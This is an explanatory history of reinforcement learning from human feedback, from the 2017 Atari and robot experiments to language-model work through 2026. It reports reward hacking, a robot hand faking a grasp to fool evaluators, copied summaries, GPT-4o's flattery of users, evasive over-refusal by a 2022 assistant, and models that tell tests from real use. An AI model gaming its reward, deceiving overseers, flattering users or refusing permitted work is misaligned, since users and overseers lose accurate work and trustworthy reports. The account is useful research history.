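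The researchers also tested whether comparisons worked better than scores. To test scores, they had the program give the reward model the exact total reward of each clip, which the model learned to predict. Comparisons worked much better on the robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that the scores were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, neither approach was consistently better. This experiment couldn't test the main reason for using comparisons, which was that people give them more consistently than scores, because the program never made mistakes.

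### Endless rallies and a false grasp

In one ablation, the researchers trained the reward model only on comparisons collected at the start of training, when the agent was acting at random. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The trouble was that the comparisons all showed random play, not that there were too few of them. The reward model for Atari was trained on 5,000, nearly as many as in a normal run. A random player misses the ball constantly and seldom scores, so the comparisons probably included many examples of losing a point and few of winning one. As the agent improved, it reached situations that no one had judged, where the model's estimates of reward were guesses. Leike and colleagues explained the rallies as reward hacking made possible by guesses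 that were too high. In a normal run, the endless rallies would soon have appeared in the clips, and people could have marked them down.

Of the findings from the 2017 ablations, the need for continuing feedback has the strongest later support. A better reward model doesn't remove that need. Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. None of these agents did significantly better than the originals, even though they had a finished reward model from the start. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models.

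Continuing feedback also has a limit, which appeared in an experiment OpenAI described in its announcement. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved because they couldn't judge depth in a flat image. More feedback of the same kind would have reinforced this behavior, since the reward model was predicting their judgments correctly. OpenAI solved this case by adding thick white lines to the image as depth cues. This fix required someone to notice the trick and know what the evaluators were missing, which is harder when the output is, say, a long text from a language model.

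### An independent reproduction

Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system as a side project and described it in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). One agent learned to move a dot to the middle of a square and another learned Pong, both from synthetic feedback. A third learned from Rahtz's own comparisons to keep level with the other cars in Enduro. Rahtz had shortened the game so that the weather didn't change, which avoided the confusion over backgrounds reported in the 2017 paper.

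Rahtz's reproduction used one reward model instead of three, picked clips at random and asked for feedback at a constant rate. It still worked, which suggests that the core of the method doesn't depend on these details. But Rahtz didn't attempt the robot tasks or most of the Atari games, so his reproduction confirms that the method can work but leaves most of the paper's numbers unchecked.

Rahtz's experience suggests that the method was harder to get working than one of the conference reviewers thought, even allowing for the project being partly a way to learn. The reviewer had called the paper a trivial extension of earlier methods, without any major difficulties. Rahtz's project took eight months instead of the planned three and cost about $850 in computing. Settings for the dot task that had seemed fine succeeded in only one of three repeat runs. Rahtz also lost a couple of months to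 a mistake in how the program scaled its images and rewards, during which the reward model's accuracy looked good.

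## From simulated robots to language models, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI first tried the method on text in the year the paper came out. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls building a prototype in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, who went on to develop the first GPT models. It used an older kind of neural network, and the results didn't look good enough to scale up. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first project on language models in 2019. Meanwhile, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues took the Atari work further, but Brown did not co-author their study.

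### GPT-2 learns from comparisons

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. They trained it on four tasks: continuing a book passage in a cheerful tone, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles.

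Brown is the fourth of the eight authors. His address on the paper is at OpenAI, so he had returned from Google Brain by then. The paper doesn't state who did what, and there is no equivalent of the 2017 line about pinging @tom, so his part in it is even harder to determine.

The basic procedure of comparisons, reward model and RL was the one from 2017. Each person now saw four texts instead of two clips, which meant reading the prompt only once for every four texts. The formula for predicting the choice is the 2017 one with more terms:

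P̂[y₁ is best] = exp(r(x, y₁)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y₄ are the four texts, and r is the reward model. If the texts have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the predicted chance that the person picks the first is 7.389 / 13.825, or 0.53. The reward model scores each text as a whole, whereas the 2017 model scored every step of a clip and added up the results.

The project also provided some evidence on whether people give comparisons more consistently than scores, which the 2017 ablation couldn't test. In an earlier version, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the model's writing changed.

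The biggest change was that training started with GPT-2, which could already write passable English, whereas the Atari agents had started with random moves. Training only had to shift GPT-2 toward the texts that people preferred. The reward model also started from GPT-2, because scoring text required a grasp of language.

A pretrained model can also lose what it has learned, since RL will push it toward any text that the reward model overrates. In a test with an automatic measure of cheerfulness as the reward and nothing to hold the model back, it wrote strings of words like "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model, an idea they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues:

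R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes text y after prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the same probability for the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made each of the 75 tokens in a news summary twice as likely as before. The logarithm is then 75 × 0.693, or about 52, and with β at 0.1, the value used for news, the penalty is 5.2. The team had scaled the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 across the original model's texts, so the summary's reward would have to be 5.2 standard deviations higher to offset the penalty. The penalty also keeps the model writing the kind of text on which the reward model's predictions are reliable.

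For the two style tasks, labelers preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to those from the original model 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons brought no further improvement.

Training the model to summarize took 60,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news. But the model had mostly learned to copy. In its summaries, 71 percent of the sentences for Reddit and 98 percent for news came straight from the source. Using the first three sentences of the source as the summary did slightly better with labelers than the model did.

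Copying did keep the summaries accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 6 of each for the original model. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, so copying may just have been the easiest way for the model to be accurate. That doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to good human summaries. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking mainly for copying, because it is quick to spot, and admitted that they had not noticed this during training.

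They partly blamed the continuous loop inherited from 2017. The loop did seem to help with summaries, where labelers chose the model trained this way about two times in three when comparing it with one trained only on judgments of the original model's texts. But by the time the system identified a careless labeler, it might already have trained on that person's answers, and a bug in any part of the system stopped the whole process. They recommended collecting judgments in batches instead.

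A bug introduced in a code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the model toward fluent text that labelers would rate as low as possible. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

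### GPT-3 and InstructGPT

The next step was a 2020 paper on summarization by Stiennon and colleagues. Brown was not an author. According to Christiano, the paper improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. That year Brown was lead author of the paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 was not trained on human comparisons, but it became the starting point for the next stage of RLHF.

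The two projects had a common motive, at least in hindsight. In *Building Anthropic*, one of Anthropic's co-founders, apparently Amodei, says RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the earlier models weren't smart enough for it. Amodei had said something similar in 2019, when he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with". *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay critical of Anthropic, quotes the remark.

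"The whole reason" is probably too strong. Another co-founder immediately adds that the safety team worked on scaling partly to forecast AI progress, so that others would take its concerns seriously. Hao also writes that Amodei argued for a very large GPT-3 to extend OpenAI's lead over its competitors. Still, the 2019 remark predates GPT-3, so the wish to apply human feedback to larger models wasn't invented afterwards.

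Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the result InstructGPT. Brown had left for Anthropic and was not an author, though Christiano and Leike were. Forty contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used RL to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The examples covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000, and many of these prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

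Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

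Most of the contractors who judged these answers had also supplied training data, which might have biased the result in InstructGPT's favor, but contractors who had supplied none preferred it at about the same rate. More importantly, InstructGPT had learned from written examples as well as comparisons, so RLHF alone doesn't explain why people preferred it to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also said that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

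### Anthropic's two papers of 2022

Brown co-wrote both of Anthropic's 2022 papers on feedback, each of which has a statement of contributions. The first, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), credits him with leading the engineering, "including efficient pretraining, sampling, and the stability and design of RL systems". This is the clearest record of Brown working on RLHF, and it is consistent with his having been an engineer in 2017. Ben Mann led the work on the interface for collecting feedback, which was probably closer to Brown's job on the original paper.

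Crowdworkers held conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so that the model could learn what to avoid. Anthropic retrained the reward model and the assistant on new conversations about once a week, a compromise between the continuous feedback loop of 2017 and training on a single batch of feedback.

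The two goals conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of judgment did much worse than chance on the other, though training on a mixture of both worked, especially in large models. The feedback training made small models worse at standard language tests but improved the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on tests without worked examples, which somewhat supports the idea that the method needed large models.

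The assistant also often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by replacing the human judgments of harm with a model's. They wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten principles. They had a model criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers in light of these principles, then trained it on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers according to a principle, and its choices replaced the crowdworkers' choices in training the reward model. People still judged helpfulness.

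Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human judgments of harm. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, an instruction that the people who trained the older assistant had not received. Even so, changing a few sentences of a constitution is much easier than collecting tens of thousands of new human labels.

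The contribution statement credits Jared Kaplan with developing the main ideas, in discussion with Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath. Brown's role was again in engineering, leading the work on efficient sampling (generating text from the model quickly). He also helped with pretraining. Sampling is a large part of the work because the model has to write, criticize, rewrite and compare its own answers.

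### Training for approval

A reward model predicts what people will approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object was an example of this difference in 2017, as were the copied summaries in 2019. The problem reached a mass audience in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

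Too much training against an imperfect reward model is harmful even when the human judgments are sound. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, so the assistant was learning the first model's quirks. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem, and fresh comparisons also help, but neither corrects judgments that people consistently get wrong.

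Some critics argue that RLHF hides problems by training away whatever looks bad. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it, or with deliberately weak judges, and study what goes wrong. He thinks RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. This is a good argument for research but less reassuring about products. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its published report on testing the model, describes internal representations that can largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behavior have so far been modest, but good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested.

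### Work that people can't judge

People can judge a backflip in a few seconds, but to judge a summary they have to read the source, and most raters may be unable to judge a long proof or a large program. Even when comparing cheerful continuations of a text, two of the researchers in Ziegler and colleagues' study picked the same one out of four only 62 percent of the time, and two hired labelers agreed only 38 percent of the time. Random guessing would produce 25 percent agreement.

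Christiano accepts this objection. He expected simple versions of RLHF to struggle because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate, and says he worked on RLHF partly to get others interested in fixing that problem. Proposed fixes include giving human judges AI assistants and having two models debate in front of a judge. Both methods still learn from expensive judgments, so they needed something like RLHF first. He doesn't claim to know whether the problem will become fatal before AI transforms society.

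*Constitutional AI* offers a partial answer by having models do more of the judging. Bai and colleagues say this could work for very capable systems if the supervising model improves along with the one it supervises and keeps to the intended goals. The second condition is hard to check without people who can judge the work, so the original problem remains. Bai and colleagues also warn that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have barely observed.

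### Did RLHF speed up the race?

*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay that describes itself as unbalanced, credits a small group including Brown with making ChatGPT possible. It argues that RLHF made GPT models safe only on the surface but fit to sell, and so hastened the development that RLHF's inventors worried about.

Christiano published his defense in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway. He also argued that holding it back would have left the public unaware of what AI could do and led to a more abrupt shock later. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

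A critic in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this hard to believe, arguing that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to its chat format, easy access and the public's ignorance of how good the models already were. Their disagreement narrowed once it was clear that the critic was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of yearly AI investment, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent. Christiano then guessed that the release of ChatGPT had sped up progress by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16.

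The disagreement depends largely on how well imitation alone would have worked. InstructGPT's results give the critic some support, since Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred InstructGPT to a baseline, apparently GPT-3 trained only on written examples, 73 percent of the time. That is a clear improvement, but it can't show whether a chatbot without RLHF would have failed in the market. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse than ChatGPT and seemed to have had no RLHF, but the claim that it had no RLHF relied on another commenter's guess.

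Christiano also said that the stronger case against people like him was that they had helped train language models at all, rather than that they had worked on RLHF. If Christiano is right, Brown is more open to criticism for GPT-3 than for the 2017 paper.

### Human judgments beside other rewards

Laboratories no longer need a separate reward model to learn from comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), of which Brown is not an author, introduced a method that adjusts the language model directly. It relies on a relationship that Ziegler and colleagues had already written down. With the drift penalty in place, the best possible model gives each text a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

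r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels in the comparison. The language model's own probabilities can then replace the reward model, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In the original experiments, the method matched or beat RLHF on summaries and single replies. It removes the RL, but people's choices, including any mistakes, still define the goal.

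For mathematics and programming, laboratories can often do without those choices. A program can check a final answer or run code against tests, and the result can serve as the reward, as the score does in an Atari game. Bai and colleagues anticipated this in 2022, when they wrote that many sources of truth don't depend on human judgment. But automatic checks bring back the problem of the boat race, because a model may pass the tests without solving the task.

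Anthropic still gives its models a constitution, whose written principles cover some of what tests can't. Its system card for Sonnet 5 describes the model as the first to criticize the constitution's rule about following hard constraints. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of refusing harmless requests on sensitive topics, the fault that crowdworkers had encouraged in 2022. The same models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic dealt with most of this problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and planned to address it when training later models.

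Human comparisons have the clearest advantage where no test exists. Bai and colleagues expected them to help most with judgments that people make easily but would struggle to write as a rule or a program. Examples include judging whether a backflip looks good or whether a reply to someone in distress has the right tone.
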